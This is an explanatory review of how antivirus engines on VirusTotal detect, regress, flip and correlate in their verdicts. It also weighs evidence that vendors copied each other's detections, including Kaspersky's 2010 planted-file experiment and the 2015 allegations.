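In the 2008 City University data, each of the 26 engines detected at least 55% of the samples in the first scan and kept detecting them in every later one. Detection delays for the remaining samples varied widely between engines, even among the 160 hardest samples. Bishop and colleagues concluded that a second engine can shorten the at-risk time, and Cukier and colleagues found the same in the 2012 data, but neither paper gives an average number of days saved. An engine with a short average delay can leave more samples undetected for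 the entire 30 days than a slower one, so buyers should look at both the average delay and the number of samples never detected.

An engine can also regress, which means it stops detecting a file it flagged before. In the 2008 data, one engine regressed on 586 of the 1,599 samples and another on 374. Even the engine with the fourth-lowest miss rate regressed on 36. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may delete a signature because it caused false alarms, or replace many specific rules with fewer general ones to speed up scanning.

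A second engine can cover such gaps. Gashi and colleagues show one sample that two engines each repeatedly detected and then missed again, but both missed it on the same day only once, on day seven.

*A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues, 2014) tracked 46 engines on 2,185 malware samples for 135 days from November 2012. It counted regressions, where an engine stops detecting a sample it had previously detected. Comodo, AVG and AntiVir never regressed, while MicroWorld-eScan regressed 21,494 times, across 2,023 samples. McAfee's gateway edition missed malware in only 0.07% of scans but still regressed on 117 samples.

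The researchers also checked whether regressions coincided with changes in the names that engines gave to malware, since a new name suggests that the vendor has changed its detection rules. For three engines, the correlation was at least 0.7. The researchers suspect that some vendors do not test updates thoroughly against malware they already detect, but they could observe only the verdicts, not the vendors' procedures. A buyer who tests a pair of engines on one day cannot assume that the pair will perform the same way a month later.

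### Easy samples and old engines

The City University samples were mostly easy to detect. The 26 engines missed each of three quarters of the 2008 samples in no more than 2.4% of scans. The honeypots attracted malware that spreads by itself through known weaknesses, which vendors can collect in the same way. In the collection from 2012 and 2013, ClamAV classified three quarters of the files as worms. CloudAV's samples came from more varied sources, and its average engine missed 40% of the samples from the last week. Neither collection shows how engines would perform against a file that an attacker wrote for one target and tested against those engines beforehand.

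By uploading samples to VirusTotal, which passes them on to vendors, the City University researchers unintentionally gave vendors a chance to add signatures. This probably shortened the at-risk times and reduced the misses in later scans. An attacker who keeps a file off VirusTotal doesn't give vendors that chance.

The City University studies covered only Windows and MS-DOS programs and included no harmless files. They tested the VirusTotal versions of the engines, which the researchers describe as signature-based components, rather than the vendors' full products.

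*Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (Algaith, Gashi and colleagues, 2016) tested nine vendors' full products and their VirusTotal versions on 3,605 malware samples from late 2013. Both versions scanned the same files on the same days. Surprisingly, the VirusTotal version had the lower miss rate for seven of the nine vendors. McAfee's full product, for example, missed malware in 4.1% of scans, while its VirusTotal version missed 1.9%. AVG was the clearest exception, with a miss rate of 0.06% for the full product and 1.7% on VirusTotal. AVG's was also the only full product that caught everything its VirusTotal version caught.

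The VirusTotal versions were therefore not generally weaker at recognising submitted files. The comparison may still understate what a full product can do on a customer's computer, where behaviour monitoring can stop a program after it starts. If that happens often, fewer malicious programs might get past both full products than past both VirusTotal versions, but the first product would also leave fewer for the second to catch.

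## A year of daily scans and other long observations of engines

Researchers have followed large sets of unverified files for months or years to learn how engines treat the mix of files that users submit and why two engines return the same verdict. Studies of captured malware reveal little about either question.

The most detailed record is in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). Zhu, Shi and colleagues picked 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, and had VirusTotal rescan them every day for 396 days. They deliberately mixed 7,197 files that at least one engine flagged on the first day with 7,226 that none did. They lost 18 days of data to power cuts and server failures, and excluded 13 engines that joined or left VirusTotal during the study. The remaining 65 engines returned about 342 million daily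 verdicts.

Nobody established which of these files were actually malicious, so the data show how engines agree and change, but not how often they miss malware or raise false alarms. "Benign" here means only that an engine did not flag the file.

### Label flips

A label flip is a change in one engine's verdict on an unchanged file between two scans. Zhu and colleagues counted 2.57 million of them, or about one for every 130 daily verdicts. Of these flips, 68% were part of a brief reversal, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Some engines kept switching back and forth for up to 19 days.

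The flips were very unevenly spread. Almost half of the files had fewer than ten in the year, while files with any flips averaged 196. Three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced just over a third of the total.

The researchers sorted the flips by cause, using the engine versions and update dates in VirusTotal's reports. About 67% followed an update, so the vendor had presumably changed its detection rules. Another 3% arose because VirusTotal runs many copies of each engine and does not update them all at once. On one day, such a mismatch briefly changed CrowdStrike's verdict on most of 3,739 files. In 15% of cases, an engine with the same version and update date returned different verdicts on consecutive days, which the researchers could not explain. The reports for the remaining 15% lacked the information needed to identify a cause.

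So nearly a fifth of the flips were probably unrelated to a vendor's assessment of the file. Some of the regressions in the City University data may have had the same cause, since those researchers also used VirusTotal's copies of the engines.

Waiting for verdicts to settle did not help much in the daily scans. Every file that any engine ever flagged had at least one more verdict change after day 50. All 65 verdicts stayed the same after that day only for the 1,352 files (9.37%) that no engine ever flagged. Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier assumed that verdicts settle within four weeks of a file's first submission.

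The researchers repeated the exercise on 2,071 new Android apps over 46 days and again found that most flips (61%) were brief reversals, but the unstable engines were different. Microsoft's engine produced 41% of the flips on Android apps, although it was not among the three least stable engines on Windows programs.

### Engines with nearly the same history

Daily scans let researchers compare when engines change their verdicts as well as what the verdicts are. Zhu and colleagues wrote each engine's verdicts on a file as a string of zeros and ones and cut the string into weeks. For each week they counted the changes from benign to malicious and from malicious to benign, and recorded the longest runs of zeros and of ones. They then compared two engines' lists of these numbers by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are identical, and averaged the result over all files.

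Under this strict measure, two engines that both flag a file permanently but start a week apart score only about 0.98 on it over the year. The researchers grouped engines whose average similarity was within 0.01 of a perfect score, which put 16 of the 65 engines into five groups.

| Group | Known connection |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData, MicroWorld-eScan | Probably Bitdefender's engine, except for ESET |
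| Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Cyren | One vendor for the two McAfee engines, none known for the others |
| Avast, AVG | Merged in 2016 |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Same vendor |

The average pair scored above 0.99 on 14,147 files (98% of the collection) in the group of six, and on 97% in the group of four. The other 49 engines were in no group at this setting. When the researchers relaxed the limit from 0.01 to 0.2, the groups merged into one group of 28 engines, and 37 engines remained ungrouped.

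The choice of files pushes all these figures up. Two engines that never flag a file have identical histories for it, and on the first day half of the files in the collection had no detections from any engine. Suppose that half of a collection is harmless and that two engines never raise a false alarm but each miss 10% of the malware. If their misses are independent, they agree on 91% of all files. If their misses are correlated with a phi of 0.5, they agree on 95.5%. Agreement rises only slightly, but the share of malware that both miss rises from 1% to 5.5%.

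Agreement on files that no engine flagged does not explain the tight groups, though. Even if the average pair in the group of six matched on all 7,226 files that no engine flagged on the first day, it must also have matched on at least 96% of the other files. For the group of four, the minimum is 93%. All the other pairs of engines scanned the same files, and most were much less alike.

Easy malware also complicates averages over the whole collection. The published counts imply that 6,733 files were flagged by at least 40 engines on some day and that 6,975 were never flagged by two engines on the same day. Only about 700 files, or 5%, fall in between. The choice of a second engine probably matters most for these disputed files, but they have little weight in the average.

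*An Analysis of Android Malware* reports that in a collection of 2.47 million Android apps, all malicious, no two VirusTotal engines both flagged more than 52% of the samples. Most of the engines detected little of this malware, so the low overlap does not mean that they complemented each other well. Two engines that each detect half of a collection, for example, may miss the same half.

### Why engines agree

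Common ownership is the simplest cause. Avast and AVG have belonged to the same company since 2016, and McAfee and K7 each had two entries in VirusTotal's list. Ownership also changes. Commtouch, for instance, renamed itself Cyren and bought F-Prot, so a list of brand names from one year may overstate the number of separate vendors in another.

Licensed engines that vendors ship under their own names are harder to spot from outside. For *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections for training classifiers, Joyce, Raff and colleagues used VirusTotal reports on about 40 million malicious files. They looked for products whose malware names had very similar formats, then checked public information for a business connection. Eleven products in their data used Bitdefender's engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. ALYac and Qihoo 360 each used engines from several other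 vendors.

Because of these connections, the *MalDICT* software merges matching labels from related products into a single vote. Without that correction, one finding by Bitdefender's engine could appear as eleven flags in VirusTotal's count. The correction covers only publicly known relationships, and it may overcorrect for products that add substantial detection methods of their own.

Licensing probably explains why most engines in the largest group gave similar results in the daily scans. Bitdefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, GData and MicroWorld-eScan had almost identical histories on an example file that Zhu and colleagues published, and they formed a group again on Android apps. ESET-NOD32 was grouped with them on Windows programs, but it differed from them on the example file and was not in their group on Android apps. Its similarity to them on Windows programs therefore probably has another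 cause.

Engines from unrelated vendors can also become similar because the vendors learn from the same samples. VirusTotal shares samples with vendors, so several may add detection for a new file within days of each other. Daily rescans probably add to this effect.

Two engines sometimes agree because both are right. If two competent vendors separately analyse an obvious piece of ransomware, both should flag it, and this agreement doesn't hurt the buyer. An overall similarity score combines such agreement with shared misses, and nobody can separate the two without knowing which files are malicious.

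The group of Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren does not fit any of these explanations neatly. Three different companies ran these engines, yet their histories were nearly the same on 97% of the files. Microsoft and McAfee also appear together in an older and much larger collection that Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) analysed in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, so the similarity is unlikely to be an accident of the files from one day in August 2018. Shared samples, an undisclosed agreement or one vendor following another's verdicts could each explain the similarity.

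The same analysis found several more groups of engines with no public connection. It also grouped beta engines from Fortinet and McAfee, which the researchers attribute to a partnership between the two companies. But the joint product they cite came out in 2019, three years after their data ends, so that explanation is a guess. A buyer who asks vendors about ownership and licences would find many, but not all, of the strongest links.

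### Changes over a decade

Joyce and colleagues used 25 million VirusTotal reports from May 2006 to May 2016, with verdicts from 93 engines on files from VirusShare, a public malware collection. For each pair of engines, they calculated the share of files on which both returned the same verdict. With only one report per file, they could not observe flips, but they could compare the engines month by month.

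Average agreement between engines rose and fell considerably within short periods. Changes in VirusTotal's list of engines explain little of this, because on average only about one engine joined or left per month. In early 2009, however, VirusTotal removed fourteen engines, and average agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.679. The researchers also found two periods, in April and May 2011 and from July 2014 into 2015, when relationships shifted across much of the industry for unknown reasons. They advise treating labels from those months as suspect.

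Individual engines could change just as fast. AegisLab's score for how closely it followed the main pattern of agreement fell from 0.575 in February 2014 to 0.146, then rose to 0.716 by August. The files also changed from month to month, and their number varied by a factor of up to a thousand, so part of the movement may come from the malware rather than the engines. In either case, a correlation measured two years ago may no longer hold.

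Joyce and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the agreement comes from direct links between engines, such as licensing and copying. Their method gives each engine a score and multiplies two engines' scores to account for part of their agreement. It then subtracts that part and repeats the process on what remains. After 16 rounds, the scores accounted for 60.6% of all agreement on whether files were malicious. They concluded that direct links explain less than experts had thought and that the remaining agreement must have more complex causes.

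That conclusion is doubtful, because engines without any link can produce the same pattern. If two engines independently detect shares d₁ and d₂ of a malware collection, they agree on

d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

of the files. Each term is a product of one number per engine, so two sets of scores would be enough to describe all the agreement, although neither engine had influenced the other. If some files are harder than others, the description needs more sets of scores, but still no links. The 60.6% is therefore not an estimate of how much agreement is due to licensing or copying. The evidence that relationships change over time does not depend on this interpretation.

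### Scanners for web addresses

VirusTotal also checks web addresses, with a partly different set of vendors. For *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2023), Choo, Nabeel and colleagues collected every VirusTotal report from July 2019 to January 2022 on addresses that at least one scanner had flagged. The reports covered 1.58 billion addresses and up to 95 scanners. The researchers also assembled smaller sets of addresses that experts had checked by hand, including about 16,000 phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, and 6,700 addresses that hosted malware.

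Many scanners were specialists. In the checked sets, 51% of scanners flagged no phishing addresses, and 40% flagged no addresses that hosted malware. BitDefender, for example, did well on phishing and poorly on malware. Two scanners that specialize in different kinds of attack clearly complement each other if the buyer faces both kinds.

Correlation also depended on the type of attack. Among scanners that detected phishing, 27% were highly correlated with others in what they flagged, compared with 5% of those that detected malware addresses. The researchers compared scanners only on addresses that both flagged, so harmless pages that neither flagged did not inflate the correlation. When two scanners also had to agree on the type of attack, only 3% were highly correlated in either category.

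Choo and colleagues say a high correlation between two scanners can mean that one takes its verdicts from the other's blocklist, in which case the second flag adds no information, or that they reach the same verdict by separate methods, in which case the second flag is real confirmation. They suggest using the attack type each scanner reports to distinguish these cases, since scanners that flag the same addresses but describe them differently may be examining different evidence. This test is rough, because a vendor could import an address from someone else's list and attach its own description.

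Some correlated scanners were consistently faster than others. When Webroot and alphaMountain.ai both flagged a phishing address, Webroot always flagged it first. The fastest scanners for phishing included OpenPhish and PhishLabs, while Kaspersky and Fortinet were among the fastest for malware. Since malicious pages often disappear within days or hours, a buyer would gain little by adding a slower scanner that flags the same pages. MalSilo was a more promising addition because it shared few detections with other scanners and was usually the first to make those it did share.

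However, VirusTotal's records may not reflect the order in which vendors detected a page. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (2019), a smaller study of phishing scanners, Peng, Yang and colleagues found that new scan results did not reach VirusTotal immediately and that some vendors' own scanners returned different results from their versions on VirusTotal.

Specialisation and correlation both distort a majority vote. Choo and colleagues tested whether the most common label could separate phishing addresses from those that hosted malware. The table shows the share of each type that each of three methods recognised correctly.

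| Method | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 93.0% | 19.9% |
| Classifier trained on the scanners' labels | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Same, with correlated scanners in groups | 93.6% | 90.5% |

Most of the improvement on malware came from learning how much to rely on each scanner's label, and a smaller part came from accounting for correlation. The 19.9% figure is puzzling because the same paper reports that 78.5% of all labels on malware addresses were "malware", so a majority vote should have been much more successful. The comparison between the two classifiers is more trustworthy, but it concerns only the type of attack, since every address in the test was malicious.

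### One flag or two

Most researchers who use VirusTotal count the engines' flags without weighting them. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that relied on the service. Of the 93 that explained how they turned verdicts into a single label, 82 used a threshold. One flag was enough in 50 of these, 24 required a larger fixed number, and eight required a share of the engines. In ten papers, the researchers used only engines they considered reputable, but they gave no clear criterion and chose different engines. In 104 of the 115 papers, the researchers looked at just one scan.

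A threshold of one was much less common in the later review by Abuadbba and colleagues. Practice may have improved, or the difference may come from how the papers were selected, since the two reviews covered different ones.

The daily scans show how much the choice of threshold matters. For each threshold, the researchers checked whether a file's combined verdict stayed the same for all 396 days.

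| Flags required | Always benign | Changed at least once | Always malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 41.6% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 3.1% | 48.6% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 30.2% | 16.5% |

With a threshold of one flag (the any-flag rule), two researchers who scanned the same collection on different days could disagree about thousands of files. Requiring a second flag almost eliminated these disagreements. Thresholds from 2 to 31 kept the share of files whose labels changed below 10%, while a threshold of 50 raised it to 45%.

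A combined verdict changes only when the number of flags crosses the threshold. Most files in this collection had either no more than one flag at a time or a large number of them, so the count rarely crossed a threshold in between. Under the any-flag rule, a stray flag from any of the 65 engines could turn a benign verdict into a malicious one. Nearly 4,000 files had verdicts that changed only because of such brief flips. With the brief flips removed, the share of files whose verdict changed fell from 41.6% to 14.3% at a threshold of one flag and from 3.1% to 1.8% at a threshold of two. A user can find brief flips by submitting a file on three consecutive days, but a system that must block or admit a file immediately cannot wait.

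The two-flag rule works best if the second flag comes from a separate source. If Bitdefender's engine wrongly flags a harmless file, several products that license it may do the same, and the file reaches the threshold because of a single error. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to engines in the same group. Counting each of their five groups as one vote would reduce the 65 votes to 54.

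Using only a few well-regarded engines also gave stable results. With the nine engines that earlier papers had called reputable and a threshold of one, only 1.8% of files changed labels. This is partly because nine engines have fewer chances to raise a stray flag than 65 do.

### Stable verdicts that are wrong

An engine can easily give stable verdicts without being accurate. Avast-Mobile was the most stable engine in the daily scans because it never flagged any of the 14,423 Windows programs. Verdicts are just as stable when every engine misses the same malicious file all year, which may have happened with some of the 1,352 files that no engine ever flagged.

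VirusTotal does not regularly rescan old files on its own, so a verdict can also look stable because nobody has requested a new scan. *Maat* (2020), by Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, describes two nearly identical Android apps, one of them listed as malware in a public research collection. VirusTotal's latest reports on both dated from 2013, when 14 engines had flagged the listed app and none had flagged the other. When the researchers requested new scans in 2018, 17 engines flagged each app, and the previously unflagged one turned out to be adware, software that pushes unwanted advertising.

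Six months later, the counts had dropped to 11 and 10. A rule that required one flag would still have classified both apps as malicious, while a rule that required flags from half of the engines would have classified both as benign at every scan since 2013. The second rule's results were stable, but they were wrong if the researchers are right about the adware.

Even when the number of flags stays the same, different engines may be raising them. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes a malicious app whose count did not change between two scans because one engine, Zillya, had started to flag it and another, Trustlook, had stopped. Two other apps lost correct flags when VirusTotal removed the engines that had raised them. The test included only ten malicious apps, too few to show how common these effects are. Still, anyone who uses a fixed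 threshold has to recheck it when the set of engines changes.

A newer verdict is not necessarily better either. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps for studying how malware changes over time, includes updated VirusTotal records for more than a million samples. Some samples that had counted as malware now count as benign. The paper attributes these changes to advances in antivirus engines. Some probably are corrections of old false alarms, but others could be regressions like those Gashi and colleagues observed.

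Researchers can look for joint misses by comparing similar files. Van Liebergen and colleagues sorted 235 million files from VirusTotal into groups with the same structural fingerprint, a code that VirusTotal computes from features such as a program's imported functions and file size. In about 29,000 groups, several engines had flagged most of the files, but 190,000 files in those groups had no flags. Many of these are probably malware that every engine missed. The researchers did not confirm this file by file, and the method cannot find a joint miss that resembles no known malware. They also found that 0.3% of new files had no flags on their first scan and later received several, so a single early scan would have recorded a unanimous verdict that several engines later reversed.

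## Evidence that vendors copy each other's verdicts

Two engines whose past verdicts nearly match may share licensed technology, use the same samples or copy each other, and scans of ordinary files rarely show which. Some testers have therefore planted harmless files that they deliberately labeled as malicious. A rival vendor has no good reason to flag such a file, so if it does, it has probably relied on someone else's verdict. Researchers have also studied the order in which engines change their verdicts for signs of copying.

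### Planted files

By October 2009, a German computer magazine had tested for such copying with a harmless file it created. It asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to flag the file and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, according to Kalkuhl (2010), a senior virus analyst at Kaspersky.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version for a press tour in Moscow in January 2010. *On the way to better testing*, the full text of Kalkuhl's article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the design. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other vendors had flagged all ten files that Kaspersky had falsely detected, with up to 14 vendors per file.

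The ten files without a false detection served as a control. An engine reacting to how Kaspersky had built the files should have flagged both groups. The control group's result is the most important of the experiment, but Kalkuhl's article doesn't give it, and the support for it is thin. In a comment under *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015), a reader quotes a 2012 forum post that he attributes to Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder. According to the post, nobody flagged the control files, and rivals even adopted Kaspersky's names for the other files.

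Later accounts disagree about who made the files and how many there were. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes ten files to a German magazine, while the Reuters report in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* attributes ten to Kaspersky. The forum post describes a couple of dozen files made jointly with the magazine Computer Bild. In a statement in Quartz's *The Russian internet security firm Kaspersky is accused of sabotaging its rivals*, Kaspersky says it uploaded 20. Kalkuhl's account, written within weeks of the event, explains most of the confusion. The magazine ran one test with a single file, Kaspersky ran another with 20, and "ten" refers to the files that Kaspersky flagged.

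A similar case arose by accident two months later. Panda Security published a harmless file that let customers check their connection to its cloud service, and set its own servers to flag it. Symantec's engine marked the file as suspicious because few people had it. On 20 March, ten days after Panda's flag, Kaspersky's engine identified the file as a variant of Bredolab, an unrelated backdoor. By mid-May, 22 more engines on VirusTotal had flagged it, and 14 of them also labelled it Bredolab. Fortinet and CAT-QuickHeal used the same variant code as Kaspersky, "djl".

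The shared wrong name is stronger evidence than the shared flag. An engine with cautious rules might flag an unusual file on its own, but it would be unlikely to pick the same wrong family. The 22 engines include three from McAfee and two from Trend Micro, so fewer than 22 companies followed. Kaspersky may itself have followed another vendor, since Panda had flagged the file first. It had withdrawn its detection by early June.

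In 2015, Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about another test, which his company had run more than three years earlier. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to antivirus testing laboratories and told them the files were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first. A week later, half of the products flagged the two files Dr.Web was tracking, although Dr.Web's own engine never did.

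The increase within a week suggests copying, but this test is weaker evidence than Kaspersky's. Dr.Web did not plant a false detection, so nobody knows which verdict the later engines might have copied. The modifications could have triggered the first seven detections, and some of the other vendors may have needed longer to react to the same features. Sharov also didn't mention testing unmodified files for comparison.

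### Objections to Kaspersky's test

The Slovak company ESET, whose engine had not flagged the files, criticised the experiment in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). Several of the vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one had classified them as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner, which ESET considered defensible as a temporary measure. A vendor might also copy a verdict until its analysts have looked at the file and then drop it, so a count on the tenth day would include such provisional flags.

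ESET also cited a report that at least two products later flagged a "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET suspected that a vendor had turned the false detections into a general rule against programs built this way. If so, the copied error had spread to files that Kaspersky had nothing to do with, and ESET thought Kaspersky would share the blame.

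Kalkuhl had already conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the flags, and that Kaspersky had sometimes flagged a file because of other vendors' verdicts. He blamed product tests for the copying. Magazines wanted tests on hundreds of thousands of samples, far more than a tester could check by hand, so testers treated a file as malware if enough scanners flagged it. ESET mentions a test that required four. Under that rule, a false alarm shared by four engines counts as a miss for every engine that correctly doesn't flag the file, so a vendor can improve its score by copying the mistake.

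The two companies soon settled most of their differences. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley wrote that they agreed on all major points and that VirusTotal was not at fault. The title refers to a false alarm that passes from one vendor to the next because nobody checks it. They recommended testing under realistic conditions with smaller collections of properly verified samples.

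### The 2015 allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals into flagging legitimate files, mostly between 2009 and 2013. In the story as reproduced by iTnews, they said that staff had submitted doctored copies of common software to VirusTotal so that rival engines would later flag the real programs. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets and said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly in retaliation for copying. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

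Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. In its statement to Quartz, it contrasted the accusation with its 2010 experiment, which it had made public and had run with files that no customer needed. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that his company had been a victim itself. In November 2012, its products flagged the Steam game client, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ messenger. Its researchers had earlier received several dozen doctored copies of these programs and stored them as malware. Later updates to the real programs resembled the stored copies closely enough to set off false alarms.

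Other companies described similar incidents. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer code because it looked like a doctored file that Microsoft had previously classified as malicious. Microsoft's researchers then found hundreds, and eventually thousands, of doctored files. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG's former technology chief recalled about four waves of bad samples a year for four years.

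These accounts leave little doubt that someone attacked the industry in this way, but the evidence against Kaspersky is weak. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers. So did much of the industry in 2013, according to The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015), an opinion piece sceptical of the allegation. It quotes a Symantec manager who said his company had investigated the attacks and did not suspect Kaspersky. According to Eugene Kaspersky himself, vendors who discussed the attacks at a private meeting in 2013 did consider whether another antivirus company was responsible, but they reached no conclusion.

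Whoever was responsible, the attacks show that engines can share an error even if no vendor copies another's verdict. Several companies received the same doctored samples, analysed them with automated systems and made the same mistake, which suggests that separate analysis gives limited protection when the samples come from a common source.

By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because vendors no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily. The planted files from 2010 are therefore a poor guide to how much vendors copy each other now. But the suspicion remains. In Acohido's *Is your antivirus catching fresh threats*, the security specialist Eddy Willems raises the concern that a product's engine may mostly repeat what others have already found.

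### Which engine changes first

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of influence in their year of daily scans, using a method from research on social networks. Their active influence score measures how often one engine changes its verdict shortly after another makes the same change. For engines A and B, it is

score from A to B = (A's changes that B repeats on the same file within seven days) / (all of A's changes).

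The researchers calculated it separately for verdicts that changed from benign to malicious and from malicious to benign. Cases where both engines changed their verdicts on the same day do not count, because engine A has to change its verdict first.

Suppose vendor A changes its verdict from benign to malicious on 50 files, and vendor B makes the same change one to seven days later on 20 of them. The score from A to B is 20/50, or 0.4. If B makes 400 such changes and A follows on 10 of them, the score from B to A is 0.025. The difference suggests that B follows A more than A follows B.

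A passive influence score covers cases in which B adopts a verdict that A has already held for at least seven days. The researchers divided the number of these changes by the number of seven-day stretches in which A kept the same verdict. The stretches overlap, so ten consecutive days with a malicious verdict count as four.

AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure had high active scores as followers of nearly all other engines, but they differed in which engines they followed most closely. For example, only Comodo strongly followed Cylance and Qihoo 360, and only AegisLab strongly followed Microsoft. Ikarus had the most influence overall on changes to a malicious verdict, but no engine strongly influenced all the others. Time windows of 14 and 28 days gave similar results.

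The lack of a universal leader conflicts with earlier accounts of the industry. Joyce and colleagues report that Mohaisen and Alrawi saw many engines following one leading product, and that they suspected copying or shared information. Joyce and colleagues also say that Zhu and colleagues found widespread copying. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that engines might instead react at different speeds to the same outside source, such as a blacklist.

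The active score also fails to adjust for how often the follower changes its verdicts anyway. AegisLab made 359,221 changes in the study, compared with an average of about 40,000 per engine. If AegisLab's changes were spread evenly over files and days, and half were from benign to malicious, it would repeat about 21% of any other engine's changes to malicious within a week by chance. An engine with an average number of changes would repeat less than 3%. F-Secure made the second-highest number of changes, so frequent changes may explain part of the high scores of at least two of the four apparent followers.

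The passive scores were much lower, and the researchers concluded that passive influence was generally weak, but the formula almost guarantees low scores. If A flags a file for 100 consecutive days, it contributes 94 stretches, while a follower that copies the verdict and keeps it adds only one change. Even an engine that copied every such verdict would score about 0.01.

The four engines that followed others on Windows programs were influential on Android apps. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that engines specialise in different kinds of malware. It also means that a buyer cannot label a vendor a copier from its verdicts on one type of file.

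### How the two kinds of evidence compare

Timing cannot distinguish copying from slow but independent work. Suppose two vendors receive the same malicious file from VirusTotal on Monday. One flags it on Tuesday and the other, with fewer analysts, on Friday. If this happens regularly, the second vendor gets a high score as a follower, even though it did all of its own analysis.

Planting a harmless file rules out this explanation, because competent analysis would not flag it. A control group helps rule out crude heuristics, and a copied wrong name makes coincidence even less likely. Together, Kaspersky's test and the Panda case are good evidence that in 2010 some vendors relied on others' verdicts without checking them properly.

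However, these results do not show how much those vendors relied on other companies' verdicts. A company might do its own work on nearly all malware and borrow verdicts only for obscure files that no customer had reported. Kaspersky's ten files would have looked just like those obscure files. The daily scans are more representative because they covered ordinary files, but they cannot show whether copying caused the engines' verdicts to match. A stronger test would plant false flags in several engines, choose at random which files receive them and follow all the files every day.

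### What copying does to a stack

A vendor that copies well-founded verdicts from dozens of rivals can protect its customers against known malware that it never analysed itself. A buyer who adds this vendor's engine to another can also benefit, if the copied verdicts come from engines the buyer doesn't already run. If the second engine only copies the first, it adds no catches under the any-flag rule.

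Vendors cannot copy a verdict on malware that nobody has flagged yet. A buyer who tests two engines on month-old samples may therefore find that both catch nearly everything, but learn little about how well they detect new malware on the day it appears.

Copying also makes the number of flags misleading. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is malicious, and that an engine flags 90% of malicious files and 2% of harmless ones. A file it flags has a 4.3% chance of being malicious. The table shows how much a flag from a second engine raises that chance. The second engine is equally accurate when it analyses a file itself, but it may instead copy the first engine's flag.

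| Second engine | Chance that a file with two flags is malicious | Harmless files that get two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Always analyses files itself | 67% | 0.04% |
| Copies half of the first engine's flags | 7.7% | 1.02% |
| Copies all of the first engine's flags | 4.3% | 2% |

If a second engine copies half of the first engine's flags, its opinion loses most of its value. The copying also raises the false alarm rate of a two-flag rule about 25-fold, because a single mistake by the first engine often produces both flags. Harley and Canto (2011), in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning*, still consider detection by several scanners more reliable than detection by one, except when false alarms cascade. They add that many of the flags mean only "suspicious", which the user already knew.

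When a false alarm spreads from one vendor to others, the software's publisher may have to contact each vendor separately to clear its program. VirusTotal (2018) notes that small firms may not get immediate attention from antivirus companies and seldom have anyone assigned to the problem, so developers or managers have to handle alerts that can stop the business.

### The case for sharing, and VirusTotal's rules

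Vendors defend using each other's results mainly by pointing to the volume of malware. In 2010 Panda described tens of thousands of new variants a day, more than any laboratory could examine by hand. Harley of ESET and Canto of Hispasec, which then owned VirusTotal, write that a laboratory might use rival scanners to sort incoming files and look more closely at those that several flag. Kalkuhl similarly says that if ten vendors identify a file as a program that downloads other malware, an analyst knows where to start.

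In a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article, Kurt Wismer argues that genuine collaboration means dividing the work. He reasons that repeating a trusted competitor's analysis of a sample wastes time that could go to samples nobody has examined. Sharov replies, in effect, that some companies leave all the work to others without their customers knowing.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different customers. A customer with one engine mostly benefits when its vendor quickly copies good verdicts, while a customer who pays for two engines to get separate judgements loses some of that independence.

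On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced new rules meant to limit abuse while preserving the exchange. It required companies to contribute an engine and asked new contributors for a certification or independent reviews from testers who follow the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). It also reminded vendors not to copy signatures unchecked. VirusTotal promised to investigate reports of abuse and terminate access for users who did not comply, but the announcement includes no routine check for copying.

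SecurityWeek reports that many saw VirusTotal's policy changes as aimed at newer companies that relied on machine learning instead of signatures. One of them, CrowdStrike, later added its engine to VirusTotal. Raimund Genes, the technology chief of the established vendor Trend Micro, welcomed the policy in *All in for security*. Three weeks after the announcement, Eugene Kaspersky complained in *Darwinism in IT security, pt. 3* (2016) that "parasites" were using VirusTotal's paid service to adopt other companies' verdicts, sometimes including the detection names.

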